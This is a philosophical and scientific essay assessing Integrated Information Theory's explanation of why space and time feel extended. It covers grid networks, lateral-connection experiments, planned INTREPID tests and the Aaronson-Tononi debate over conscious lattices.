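The argument about the discrete topology doesn't apply to the grid. That topology includes every subset of the eight units, which gives 255 non-empty regions, but the grid specifies only 133 distinctions. The full set of regions would also fail the connection test, because AB and BC share B, while AC overlaps both but doesn't contain B. Haun and Tononi's conditions are stricter than those for a topology, and most collections of regions don't meet them.

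Gangloff's other argument is harder to answer. When people look at a white screen and find regions everywhere in it, they may be relying on a habit they formed by locating objects and have since forgotten. He proposes that the concept of space comes from possibilities of movement. Someone moving a slide under a microscope and someone playing a virtual-reality game can both change what they see by acting, but only the player feels as if they are in a space. On his account, this feeling comes from learning, for example, that objects look larger as one approaches them and that turning round reveals what was behind. This is a promising explanation of why people feel surrounded by space. It explains extendedness less convincingly, because a person lying still under an empty sky still sees the sky as spread out, even though they can't judge its distance.

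Haun and Tononi respond to comparisons with topology by saying that topology defines regions and boundaries abstractly, from outside, whereas a grid's distinctions and relations are causes and effects that exist for the system itself. Comolatti and colleagues require the same of relations in time. This requirement explains why a diagram of overlapping regions has no experience of space, but not why a system with this structure should feel extended rather than feel some other way or feel nothing. For that, IIT relies on its claim that experience and structure are identical.

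Signorelli and colleagues find a tension in that claim. IIT treats experience as what exists most fundamentally, and physical things as what a conscious observer infers by observing and manipulating. Yet it explains the feel of space by the causal structure of a physical grid, so it seems to explain something fundamental by something inferred. Part of this tension is harmless, because people often explain what they know directly by something they infer, as when a doctor explains a patient's pain by an injury. The difficulty is greater for the stronger claim that physical things exist only because of some experience, since the grid would then have to explain the experience its own existence depends on.

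Pitch can be used to test whether the listed properties are enough for an experience to feel spatial. Ranges of pitch overlap, join and include each other just as stretches of a line do. Comolatti and colleagues propose directed grids for different frequency bands. If symmetric and suitably weighted links join these grids, the structure across the bands should be an extension, and IIT implies that a range of pitches should feel extended as space does. People do call notes high and low, but few would say that an octave sounds spread out the way a strip of sky looks spread out. A proponent could answer that other parts of the Φ-structure account for the difference between pitch and space. But then reflexivity, connection, fusion and inclusion wouldn't be sufficient for the feeling of space, and the proponent would have to explain what else that feeling requires.

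## Why a map of space is not enough, according to IIT

A range of pitches may have the structure of an extension without feeling spatial. Conversely, a system can handle positions well but lack that structure. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso and colleagues simulated two networks that both turn an eye until a bright dot is in the centre of its view. One contains a grid. The other contains a map, whose units respond to positions in the same orderly way but have no lateral links. They conclude that the grid's structure can account for the feel of space and that the map can't experience space at all.

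### Turning an eye towards a dot

Both networks have three layers. Seven receptors, a to g, form the retina. Each receptor drives one of seven middle units, A to G, which stand for the brain, and the middle units drive four muscle units. No layer sends anything back to an earlier one. Every middle unit has a link to itself with weight 1 and a link from its receptor with weight 0.4. The only difference between the networks is that each middle unit in the grid also has a link from each neighbour with weight 0.075.

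A receptor is ON whenever the dot falls on it, and a muscle unit turns ON if any of its inputs is ON. Only the middle units are noisy. Each adds up the weights of its active inputs, and the sum s sets the probability that it will be ON at the next step:

p(ON) = s⁵ / (0.63⁵ + s⁵)

This gives the following probabilities. The map's units always follow the column for no active neighbours.

| Unit now | Receptor | No neighbours ON | One neighbour ON | Two neighbours ON |
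|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | OFF | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0008 |
| OFF | ON | 0.094 | 0.196 | 0.336 |
| ON | OFF | 0.910 | 0.935 | 0.953 |
| ON | ON | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.989 |

If the active units all lie on one side of D, the muscles pull unequally and the eye turns towards the dot. The eye stops once the activity is balanced around D. A middle unit reacts slowly to its receptor and tends to stay ON after the dot has moved away, so a fast eye would overshoot. Grasso and colleagues therefore made the eye pick up speed gradually. They placed a dot at the outer edge of receptor a and ran 2,000 simulations of each network. Both networks typically centred the dot within 50 steps, and their median paths were indistinguishable.

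### Encoding, decoding and tuning

Grasso and colleagues then studied the middle layers the way neuroscientists study a brain. With the muscles disabled, they showed a dot to one receptor for 16 steps, showed nothing for 16 steps, and then moved to the next receptor, going along the row and back. They repeated this 16 times on 20 copies of each network. In both networks, each receptor activated its own middle unit, the kind of orderly layout seen in brain scans of the visual cortex.

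The encoding analysis tested how well a receptor's state predicts its unit's state. If a receptor was ON, its unit had a probability of about 0.5 of being ON at the next step. The decoding analysis tested the reverse. If a unit was ON, the probability that its receptor had been ON one step earlier was about 0.85. The 0.85 figure seems to exclude the blank periods. For the map, the published weights give about 0.86 without blank periods and about 0.52 with them, because units often stay ON after their receptors have turned OFF.

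To analyze tuning, Grasso and colleagues let the dot move at random through 10,000 runs of 200 steps each and recorded which muscle states went with which receptors. Five of the seven possible muscle states were selective for certain positions. The two networks' input-output functions had a correlation of 0.9715.

The lateral links cause the small remaining difference. One active neighbour roughly doubles the chance that a unit responds to its receptor, and helps the unit stay ON afterwards. The grid therefore reacts slightly faster than the map and takes slightly longer to stop. Grasso and colleagues call the networks functionally equivalent, "or nearly so".

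### What the lateral links add

The task depends on a path from receptor to middle unit to muscle. The lateral links aren't on this path and only affect how likely each step is. Without them, a dot on receptor b still activates B, and B still pulls the same muscles.

The Φ-structure depends on the links within the middle layer. The other two layers drop out of the analysis, because Grasso and colleagues note that receptors have no causes within the system and muscles have no effects within it. Unfolding the grid yields 79 distinctions, of which 7 belong to single units, 11 to pairs and 61 to larger sets. Removing the lateral links destroys the structure in four steps:

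1. Each single unit keeps its distinction, because it still has a link to itself.
2. C and D no longer influence any unit in common. Splitting CD into C and D cuts no links and costs nothing, so CD is reducible. The same is true of every larger set, and 72 distinctions disappear.
3. The purviews of the remaining seven distinctions contain only the unit itself. No two of them overlap, so connection, fusion and inclusion have nothing to hold between.
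4. Any division of the row into two groups also costs nothing, so no set of several units can be a complex. Seven separate units remain, each with one distinction.

The map's units are therefore ordered only in relation to the receptors and muscles. Nothing within the layer makes C closer to D than to G.

Grasso and colleagues report that the grid qualifies as a single entity, but they used an earlier version of IIT. Under IIT 4.0, the grid would break up into seven units, just as the map does. With every unit and receptor OFF, cutting the link from C to D lowers D's chance of staying OFF from 1 to 0.99999, a loss of about 0.00002 ibits. D alone has a φ_s of about 0.8 ibits, because its next state depends strongly on its current one. D therefore beats the whole grid as a candidate complex, and so do the other six units. The same holds with every unit and receptor ON, where the loss from the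 cut is about 0.002 ibits and D's φ_s is roughly half an ibit.

The joint distinctions are also very faint. In the dark, the effect of CD is about 0.0006 ibits, compared with 0.081 in the eight-unit grid. Both problems arise because the lateral links have to be weak for the two networks to behave alike. A designer could strengthen these links and adjust others to restore the behaviour, so IIT's general point may still hold. But these two networks don't establish it under the current version of the theory.

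### Scrambled links

Grasso and colleagues also predict what would happen if someone scrambled the links from the receptors to the middle units, and scrambled the links to the muscles to compensate. Receptor a might then drive unit E, which would pull the muscles that A used to pull. The eye would still turn towards the dot almost exactly as before. But as the dot moved steadily across the retina, the active unit would jump around the grid. According to IIT, the dot would appear at one random place after another, while the eye followed it smoothly.

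Grasso and colleagues chose the two designs to resemble two visual pathways. One runs from the retina through the thalamus to the visual cortex, where neurons have dense lateral connections, and eventually to the eye muscles. The other bypasses the cortex and runs through the pretectal nuclei, small clusters of cells whose main neurons have few or no lateral connections. Neuroscientists generally think the pretectal pathway controls reflexes without contributing to experience, and the researchers suggest the lack of lateral connections may explain why.

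But lateral links can't be the whole explanation. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* describes the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, as grid-like too. If it doesn't contribute to felt space, proponents of IIT have to show that it lies outside the relevant complex.

### Space as what the brain represents

Many people would explain felt space more simply, by saying that experience presents the surroundings as spatial because they are spatial and the brain represents them. This explains things the grid account leaves out, such as why felt positions usually match real ones, what makes an illusion an error, and why one line can look twice as long as another. A representation doesn't need to share the properties of what it represents. The word "long" is short, for example, and a brain state could likewise represent a wide sky without having a part for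 every patch of it.

Haun and Tononi reply that experience can't get its structure from something outside it. Their main example is a dream of a starry sky, which still looks extended even though the dreamer is disconnected from the environment. Evolution and learning explain how the brain came to support such an experience, but Haun and Tononi hold that only the brain's present causal powers can explain why it feels extended.

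The dream rules out a theory on which felt space requires current contact with the surroundings, but it doesn't rule out representation, because representations can be false or out of date. A forecast of rain is about rain even if the day turns out dry. A representationalist can say that the dreaming brain represents a sky that isn't there, using states that got their meaning when the dreamer was awake. The remaining dispute is whether a state's history can help determine how it feels.

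Haun and Tononi make a better argument using the example of a camera. A researcher can decode the position of a stimulus from a camera's sensor, or from the retina, at least as well as from the cortex. So a system needs more than information about position to experience space. Most representationalists would agree and add that the system must also use the information in the right way, which brings them close to functionalism.

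Another proposal keeps the lateral links but omits unfolding. It equates the felt distance between two spots with the number of synaptic steps between their neurons. In the grid, A is one step from B, two from C and three from D. These distances add up properly, unlike the counts of distinctions that Haun and Tononi use to define distance, and they grow in proportion to length. Grasso and colleagues object that step counts exist only for an observer who already knows what space is and can work them out one at a time. In the Φ-structure, by contrast, every distance has its own distinction, and all these distinctions exist at once.

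This objection is only partly convincing. The number of steps does make a causal difference within the grid, since a change in A needs at least three time steps to reach D. IIT leaves this difference out because it defines a state's causes and effects over a single step. Someone who doubts that restriction has no reason to think distance exists only in the observer's mind.

### Space as what a system can do

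Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role, which consists of what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, to experience one spot as to the left of another is to be in a state that prepares one to look left, reach left, say "left" and compare the two spots. This explains why felt space is so closely tied to action and judgement. It also avoids the odd result that a person could see a dot jumping around while tracking it smoothly and calling its path smooth.

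In *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, the philosopher David Chalmers addresses a different question, which is how people pick out spatial properties in the world. His answer, which he calls spatial functionalism, is that they pick them out as whatever normally causes their spatial experiences. One of his examples is a copy of the Earth that moves past ours at 0.87 times the speed of light. By our measurements, everything on it is half its normal length in the direction of travel, so what its inhabitants call a square is a 2:1 rectangle to us. Chalmers argues that neither they nor we are under an illusion, and that the same kind of experience represents different shapes in the two places.

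Chalmers's view takes spatial experience for granted, so it can't explain why space feels extended. It fits quite well with IIT, because the Φ-structure could determine how a square looks, and the normal cause of the experience could determine which shape it represents. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that experience inherits its spatial feel from the world, because the same feel can go with different external shapes. Chalmers also argues that experience doesn't present absolute size directly, because people on a planet where everything was twice as big would plausibly have the same experiences as we do. This fits the grid account, which defines size by relations among distinctions.

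Chalmers's discussion of left and right raises a problem for the grid. He considers Geoffrey Lee's thought experiment about Simon, who has a perfectly symmetrical brain in a symmetrical universe. A flash then appears on one side. Chalmers argues that Simon could have only one experience, whichever side we call left. The undirected grid is symmetrical in the same way. Its Φ-structure with only B active is the mirror image of the one with only F active, and nothing else in the grid distinguishes the two ends. If the experience is identical to the structure, a dot near one end should feel just like a dot near the other. Grasso and colleagues describe the dot as appearing first on the right and then in the centre, but their grid can account only for the move from an end to the centre. To make right and left feel different, the complex would need some asymmetry elsewhere.

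IIT's main rival here is functionalism about experience itself. Haun and Tononi object that functionalism explains only the few things a person does at any moment, while even the experience of a blank canvas contains countless spots and relations. Ellia and colleagues argue more generally that it is a fallacy to assume that science can and should account only for objective properties, such as behaviour, and not for how an experience feels.

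A functionalist can answer that a role includes everything a person could do, as well as what they are doing. Someone looking at a blank wall could point to any part of it or compare any two parts, and all these abilities exist at once. Dreams don't settle the matter either. A sleeper doesn't reach for the stars, but the dream can still affect memory, emotion and what the sleeper says on waking. That report is how other people know the dream was spatial.

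The map and the grid are not a counterexample to this kind of functionalism, because a functionalist can deny that either experiences space. Both networks can turn an eye, but neither can compare two distances, remember a position or describe what it sees. Grasso and colleagues say they could add circuits for attention and report, but to be a counterexample, the two systems would then have to match in all these abilities as well.

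### Space as seen from a point of view

David Rudrauf, Kenneth Williford and Bjorn Merker focus on the perspective in felt space. People experience their surroundings as arranged around themselves, and sight, touch, hearing and imagination all seem to share that arrangement. Projective geometry, the mathematics of how a scene looks from a viewpoint, describes much of this arrangement. A projection keeps straight lines straight but changes lengths. In a picture, a door twice as far away is half as tall, and parallel rails meet at the horizon.

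This accounts for depth, the horizon and the felt centre of space, all of which the grid account lacks. It also naturally describes imagining a room from another corner as a change of viewpoint. Connection, fusion and inclusion can't explain these features, because they concern only which spots overlap. Stretching the canvas or drawing it in perspective doesn't change which spots overlap, so the three properties fit a flat sheet and a receding street equally well.

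Haun and Tononi note that researchers have variously described visual space as Euclidean, spherical and hyperbolic. They expect its geometry to be complicated because it should depend on the pattern and strength of cortical connections, which vary across the visual field. These variations might produce perspective, but Haun and Tononi haven't unfolded a network that shows this. Computing a projection, as a graphics program does, would also not be enough by itself, because under IIT the result has to exist as causes and effects within the system.

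The two sides disagree more deeply about what integration is for. In *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021), Merker, Williford and Rudrauf argue that Φ measures how effectively information spreads through a varied network, and that IIT mistakes this function for consciousness. On their reading, the lateral links would let the grid pass information along the row, but whether anything feels extended would be a separate question.

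### When the reports are the same

According to IIT, two systems with all the same spatial abilities could differ in whether space feels like anything to them, because the same abilities can come from different internal causes. A functionalist about experience would deny this. A representationalist could take either side, depending on what they think makes a state a representation.

Comparing the two systems' reports can't settle this, since the reports are the same by assumption. Existing brain pathways don't provide a matched pair either. The pretectal pathway differs from the cortical one in what it contributes to memory, speech and deliberate action, so a functionalist can explain its lack of experience without mentioning lateral links. Grasso and colleagues take the idea of an input-output function from a 2019 paper by Doerig and colleagues, who concluded that theories like IIT cannot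 explain consciousness.

Indirect evidence for IIT is possible. If changing the lateral connections in a person's cortex changed how far apart things looked, while the activity of the neurons stayed the same, that would count strongly against theories that identify felt space with activity. It would count less strongly against functionalism, because the person's judgements of distance would have changed too. A series of such results, each predicted in detail from the Φ-structure, could still make IIT the best explanation of the cases where reports differ. IIT would then have to be extended to cases where reports don't differ, and how far to trust that step depends on how well functionalists can explain the same results.

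A drawback of IIT's answer is that experience can fail to match actions and judgements. Chalmers counts such a mismatch, in a person's experience of shape, as an oddity of one rival view. IIT accepts a similar mismatch for the scrambled grid, and a larger one for a map with human abilities. Such a map would describe a blank canvas in the same words as Haun and Tononi, including the overlapping spots, but everything it said about its experience would be false. Proponents of IIT can answer that they start from their own experience, not from what anyone says about it. But they can share and check their list of spatial properties only through words, and their theory implies that those words would be the same without any experience behind them.

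## Testing the account on brains and observers

An experimenter can test the account by comparing one person before and after a change to the lateral connections in their visual cortex. Comparing the reports of two different systems can't settle whether both experience space. According to *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, changing a person's lateral connections should warp the space they experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Theories that identify felt space with activity give no reason to expect this.

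### Making two dots look closer together

In *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) tried to strengthen lateral connections by repeatedly flashing two small dots at the same time. Connections between neurons that repeatedly fire together tend to strengthen, a process called Hebbian learning. Similar training had strengthened lateral connections in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats. Thirty volunteers looked at a central point while one dot flashed in the upper right of their visual field and the other in the lower right, 275 times in two minutes. Each volunteer did seven runs, with the trained dots between 3.2 and 5.6 degrees of visual angle apart.

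Before and after training, the volunteers briefly saw a pair of dots on each side and said which pair looked further apart. Song and colleagues adjusted the pair on the untrained side until the two looked equal. After training, the dots on the trained side looked closer together. This contraction was largest, averaging 3.5 per cent, when the dots on the trained side were 4.4 degrees apart, and it fell to 1.1 per cent at separations 1.2 degrees away from that. The 4.4-degree separation corresponds to about 12 millimetres of V1, which is within the reach of its lateral connections. Song and colleagues had expected such a peak, because dots that are too far apart activate neurons with no direct connection and dots that are too close activate overlapping groups.

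They also report a larger contraction of 7.2 per cent. They fitted a curve to each person's seven results, took the separation nearest the peak as that person's optimum, and averaged the results at these optima. This procedure exaggerates the peak, because seven noisy measurements will have a highest value even if the separation makes no difference. The 3.5 per cent figure, only about 0.15 degrees, is a safer estimate.

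Training also affected untrained pairs of dots. At each person's optimum, pairs 0.4 and 0.8 degrees further apart than the trained dots seemed to contract by 4.2 and 3.6 per cent. These pairs span the trained stretch, so they should shrink by the same number of degrees as it does. A stretch of 4.4 degrees would lose 0.32 degrees if it shrank by 7.2 per cent, but the wider pairs lost only about 0.20 and 0.19 degrees. These two losses are almost equal, which fits the idea that the shrinkage is in the trained stretch. Both are smaller than 0.32 degrees, as one would expect if the 7.2 per cent figure is inflated.

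Song and colleagues didn't measure the connections directly. They acknowledge that training could have changed the signals reaching V1 from the thalamus, the neurons' response gains, or attention and feedback from other areas, but argue that none of these changes would produce a peak at an intermediate separation. This is reasonable, but the statistical evidence for the peak is modest (p = 0.010). The main experiment also didn't include a condition where the two dots flashed at different moments, which should have strengthened the connections less.

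Even if the connections did change, the experiment doesn't test the most distinctive part of the prediction, because it didn't hold activity constant. Stronger lateral connections would also change how neurons respond to the test dots, so a theory based on activity could explain the contraction too. Song and colleagues assumed that stronger connections make two locations feel more closely related and therefore nearer; they didn't derive the contraction by unfolding a network. The definition of distance that Haun and Tononi published two years later depends on which distinctions lie within a region, and strengthening an existing link doesn't obviously change that.

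No independent replication appears to have been published. The project page *Visual space perception*, from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, describes a follow-up with Haun and Tononi that combines this kind of training with neuroimaging, but gives no results.

### Inactive and inactivated neurons

According to IIT, disabling neurons that are already silent should change the experience, although the pattern of firing looks the same. An inactive neuron is silent but would fire if it received the right input, so in IIT's account it contributes to experience, as the units of the all-OFF grid did. Once the neuron is inactivated, it can't fire whatever its input, so it has no causes or effects to contribute.

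*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* describes an experiment on this in mice. Optogenetics uses light to control genetically modified neurons. The experimenters plan to disable part of the visual cortex that isn't responding to the stimuli the mouse has to judge, and to check whether this changes how the mouse perceives their arrangement in space. The disabled neurons should be firing so little beforehand that silencing them has no significant effect on other cortical areas.

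This experiment would be hard to interpret because a mouse's choice is itself a product of neural activity. If disabling the silent neurons left all other activity unchanged during the trial, the mouse would choose as before, even if its experience changed. If it chose differently, some activity leading to its muscles must have changed, and a critic of IIT could say that this activity explains the changed perception. For example, active neurons might normally send signals into the silent region and get faint signals back. No behavioural experiment, with mice or people, can avoid this problem entirely. A changed choice would still be some evidence for IIT, because its proponents predicted it in advance. An unchanged choice would count against that prediction, although IIT allows experience to change without a change in behaviour.

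### Blind spots and scotomas

The mouse experiment belongs to INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration in which proponents of rival theories design experiments together and record their predictions beforehand. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025), the theorists may not change these predictions once an experiment has started. The University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* explains that the project compares IIT with two theories in which perception depends on the brain's predictions about its sensory input. Neurorepresentationalism, led by Cyriel Pennartz, holds that the brain builds conscious perception by combining information from several senses. Active inference, led by Karl Friston, holds that consciousness also requires actively sampling the world, for example by moving the eyes or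 shifting attention.

Three of the experiments bear on felt space:

| Experiment | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling silent neurons in mice | Perceived layout changes | No change | No change |
| Judging distances across the natural blind spot | Distances look smaller | Same or slightly smaller | Same, but judgements less precise |
| Judging distances across a scotoma | Distances look smaller | Same or slightly smaller | Same |

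The consortium appears not to have published results from any of them by October 2026, although the blind-spot team expected to have theirs by the end of 2025.

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The corresponding part of V1 gets direct input only from the other eye. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test 32 people on each of three tasks: comparing distances between dots, matching the areas of circles and judging the curvature of a moving dot's path. Coloured glasses let the experimenters show the stimuli to one eye at a time. IIT's proponents predict that experienced space will be contracted at the blind spot because less cortex corresponds to it.

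The same cortex serves both eyes, so if its size or its lateral connections cause the contraction, the contraction should appear whichever eye sees the dots. IIT's proponents predict it for both eyes, with medium confidence for the eye whose blind spot is being tested and low confidence for the other. A contraction limited to one eye would point to missing input as the cause. Two studies from the 1990s found little or no distortion across the blind spot. This doesn't refute the prediction, because IIT's proponents predicted only the direction of the effect. As Abbatecola and colleagues note, they didn't say how large a contraction would matter. A very small one would therefore be hard to tell from no effect, and hard to count as a success.

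A scotoma is a blind area in the visual field, and damage to the visual cortex can cause one. In *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, Haun, Monai and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with patients who have this kind of scotoma and enough intact vision on either side of it to see dots placed there. They aim to recruit 24 patients in each group. A patient sees one pair of dots on opposite sides of the scotoma and another pair in an intact part of the field, and says which pair looks further apart. If the damage has destroyed part of felt space, the pair across the scotoma should look closer together. Data collection began in 2023 and was well advanced but unfinished when they submitted the protocol.

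IIT seems to predict a large contraction here. Suppose two dots are 12 degrees apart, with 8 of those degrees inside the scotoma. If the space inside the scotoma no longer existed for the patient and nothing else changed, the dots would look only 4 degrees apart. Under the protocol, however, finding mostly contractions would favour IIT whatever their size, even though a contraction of a few per cent would fit neurorepresentationalism just as well.

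Small contractions may also be harder to detect than Haun and colleagues estimate. They simulated an observer doing about 300 trials and concluded that a shift of 6.3 per cent would be detected 95 per cent of the time. But with a standard deviation of 3.8 per cent, 6.3 per cent is the usual threshold for significance, so if the true shift were that size, about half of all measurements would fall below the threshold. The true shift would have to be about 12.5 per cent to be detected 95 per cent of the time. A patient with a smaller contraction could easily appear to have none, which is the result active inference predicts.

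The published model may not even imply a contraction. In the hexagonal grid, a unit is surrounded by six neighbours, and the smallest contiguous patch that contains two opposite neighbours has three units, including the middle one. If a lesion destroys the middle unit, the smallest such patch must go round the gap and has four units. Haun and Tononi base felt distance on such patches, so felt distance should grow. This is only a rough argument, because nobody has unfolded a grid with a hole in it, but it conflicts with Haun and colleagues' statement that none of the three theories predicts an expansion.

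The predictions also need a common rule for how felt distance depends on the Φ-structure. Song and colleagues predicted a contraction from stronger connections, whereas the blind-spot and scotoma experiments test for one from missing cortex. Both predictions could be true, since training changes the relations between spots and a lesion removes spots altogether. But unless IIT's proponents specify this rule, almost any contraction could seem to support them.

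### What lesions and stimulation show

Damage to V1 on one side of the brain can cause hemianopia, the loss of sight in half of the visual field. Haun and colleagues report that patients are generally unaware of the loss in the first hours and days. Most come to understand it later, through its effects on daily life. According to IIT, patients are unaware at first because the distinctions and relations for that half of space are gone, so there is no empty region to notice, just as people don't see darkness behind their heads.

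A proponent of predictive processing can explain the patient's unawareness differently. The brain may still represent the whole of space but receive no signals from the missing half, and the patient has no indication that signals are missing. Unawareness alone can't show which explanation is right. The "thin man" phenomenon, in which things that span a scotoma look compressed, is more specific evidence for a loss of space. But according to Haun and colleagues, the only earlier attempt to assess the felt extent of space across a cortical scotoma involved only two patients and one kind of stimulus.

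People with neglect, which usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, ignore things on their left even though their early visual cortex may be intact. An intact grid in early visual cortex is therefore not enough for normal awareness of that side. Proponents of IIT can answer that the damage affects grids in higher areas, or cuts the early grid off from the rest of the complex. Either could be true, but neglect also fits theories in which attention or higher-level representations play the main role.

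Electrical or magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex can make people see flashes of light called phosphenes. A flash usually appears at the place in the visual field that corresponds to the stimulated point. This shows that activity in these areas can produce an experience of light at a particular place without light reaching the eye. But a map without lateral connections could explain equally well where people report seeing the flashes.

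Lesions and phosphenes are good evidence that areas laid out like a map of the visual field matter for spatial experience. They don't show that the Φ-structure is responsible, because a lesion removes neurons, their activity, their connections and whatever they represent together, and stimulation changes activity. A more specific test would be to evoke two phosphenes, change the lateral connections between the two stimulated points, and check whether the phosphenes looked closer together when stimulation evoked the same activity as before.

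### Predictions about felt time

INTREPID doesn't test the account of time. Comolatti and colleagues conjecture that directed grids underlie felt time, and nobody appears to have identified such a grid in a brain since. To test their prediction that the present lengthens in proportion to the number of units, researchers would have to find the grid, count its units and agree on how to measure the present.

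The model also implies that stimulating the "now" end of the grid should make an event feel current, while stimulating the "then" end should make it feel earlier. Stimulating both ends at once should make the person experience two events in succession. On the extensional model, by contrast, two experiences that occur together should feel simultaneous.

Stimulating the grid alone might not be enough, because the model's units flip to match their sensory input and the event would last only about 30 milliseconds. Stimulating the delay line as well would let the event continue towards the then. If the experimenter started the event halfway along, the person should feel that a sound had occurred a moment ago without having heard it as happening now.

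But success here wouldn't show that the connections within the grid matter. Suppose the brain had a row of neurons for "now", "a moment ago" and "longer ago", with no connections between them. Stimulating the "longer ago" neuron could also lead someone to report an earlier event. To test IIT's account, an experimenter would have to change the connections while keeping the activity the same. Reversing the strong connections should reverse the flow, and making them equally strong in both directions should remove it.

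### Why a duration map is not a directed grid

Several brain areas contain neurons that respond most strongly to a particular duration. Centanino, Fortunato and Bueti (2026), in *Neuronal populations across the cortex underlie discrete, categorical, and subjective representations*, studied them with high-resolution brain imaging. Thirteen people saw a patch for 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and judged whether it lasted longer or shorter than half a second. In parietal and premotor areas and part of the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movement, neurons preferred durations across the whole range. Neurons with similar preferences lay close together, forming a map. In some areas further forward, preferences clustered around the middle of the range and correlated with the boundary each person used to separate short from long.

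Such a map and a directed grid are both orderly rows of units related to time. Neighbouring places on the map respond most strongly to similar durations, such as 0.3 and 0.4 seconds, whereas neighbouring units in the grid hold successive moments, such as a note and the pause after it. Two successive flashes of 0.3 seconds would therefore activate the same place on the map, but the grid would hold them in different places and in order.

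Centanino and colleagues modelled the brain's response to the end of each stimulus, when its duration is known. Their results therefore concern how the brain measures a duration, not how time feels as it passes. The researchers also didn't measure the connections between neurons, so they can't show whether neurons influence their neighbours more strongly in one direction. Even if neurons do, those connections would order durations from short to long, not moments from now to then.

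Some duration maps also seem to depend on the task. Centanino and colleagues cite studies in which the map in the supplementary motor area partly changed with the range of durations, or didn't appear when people weren't actively doing a task. Time seems to flow even when people aren't judging durations, so a map that disappears without a task is a poor candidate for the substrate of that feeling.

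Time cells, which fire at particular moments while an animal performs a repeated task, are closer to the model in that they fire in sequence. *A Passage of Time Signal in the Human Brain* (van Wassenhove, Kanter and colleagues, 2026) discusses them along with slower changes in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. But firing in sequence resembles the delay line more than the grid. To establish that time cells form a directed grid, researchers would also have to show that the neurons hold traces of several events at once and that their connections are stronger in one direction.

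That commentary is mainly about a 2025 study that scanned two people on 30 consecutive days. The patterns of connectivity between these regions and the rest of the brain were less similar the further apart two scans were. This change takes place over days, whereas the experienced present is usually estimated to last seconds at most. Van Wassenhove and colleagues also point out that the study didn't link the change to how the participants experienced the flow of time.

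## Whether the account makes simple lattices conscious

If a grid of neurons supports the experience of space because of its causal structure, a grid of other parts could support that experience too, even outside a brain. Tononi and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued about this in 2014, five years before the derivation of spatial experience from a grid appeared. Their exchange mixed the question of whether a lattice, meaning a regular network such as a grid, is conscious at all with the question of what its experience would be like. Under IIT, a lattice is conscious only if it is a complex.

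### A matrix that integrates information

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson treated IIT as an attempt to say which physical systems are conscious. He thought such a theory should agree with common sense wherever common sense gives a clear answer. He argued that IIT fails because simple systems that do nothing intelligent can have a higher Φ than a human brain.

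His calculation uses an early definition of Φ. The system has n variables, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. He splits the variables into two groups, randomises the first while holding the second fixed, and measures in bits how much the second group's next values vary. He then does the same with the groups swapped and adds the two results. The weakest split is the one with the lowest total relative to the size of its smaller group, and Φ is the total at that split.

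Aaronson's first system multiplies the list of variables by a Vandermonde matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is i to the power j − 1, modulo p. This amounts to treating the variables as the coefficients of a polynomial and finding its value at n points, as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do. Every group of outputs depends on every group of inputs as strongly as possible, so all splits tie and the definition doesn't say which one gives Φ. Aaronson therefore kept only the first half of the rows and used each row twice. The weakest split now divides the variables evenly and keeps identical rows together. Each half contains n/4 different rows, so

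Φ = (n/4) log₂ p + (n/4) log₂ p = (n/2) log₂ p

This value is half of all the information the system can hold. Aaronson says that with n around 10¹⁴, it would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain. He also worried that he had to make the variables mix less to get a definite high value. The later rule, which resolves ties by choosing the larger loss, would remove that ambiguity.

No real component connects to billions of others, so Aaronson also proposed expander graphs. In these networks each logic gate may connect to only three others, but separating any group of gates from the rest means cutting many links for the group's size. The gates can be XOR gates, which turn ON when an odd number of their inputs are ON. Signals in Aaronson's systems ran only from input to output, and Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, deny that such feed-forward networks are conscious. Aaronson responded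 by feeding each output back in as the next input.

### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)". Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, quoted it at length and answered it. Tononi accepted that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious and added that it doesn't even need to be an expander, because a square grid would do. Aaronson gave the following growth rates for Φ:

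| Network of n XOR gates | How Φ grows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expander | Up to about n | Halving it cuts a number of links proportional to n |
| Square grid | About √n | Halving it cuts about √n links |
| Line | Not at all | Halving it cuts one link, however long it is |

Tononi's positive argument starts from the blank wall, as the 2019 derivation starts from a blank canvas. He argued that some physical mechanism must specify, through its causal power, all the locations and distances a viewer is immediately aware of. A grid's causes and effects, he said, have the right form whether its elements are ON or OFF. He concluded that a grid creates space "from its own intrinsic perspective" rather than representing it for an observer.

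He also argued that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth, and that a theory should instead explain established facts about the brain. His example was the cerebellum. It has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, but it lacks lateral connections among its modules, and removing it hardly affects consciousness.

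### Thermometers and kettles

Aaronson answered that clear cases fix what a word means. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong. He thinks it is just as clear that people are conscious and walls aren't. In a follow-up post, *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, he said he could accept a theory that gave everything a little consciousness. He objected to IIT's ranking of how conscious things are, which he compared to a theory of heat that makes an ice cube hotter than the Sun and a popsicle colder. Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a doctorate on IIT under Koch, agreed that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness but isn't sufficient.

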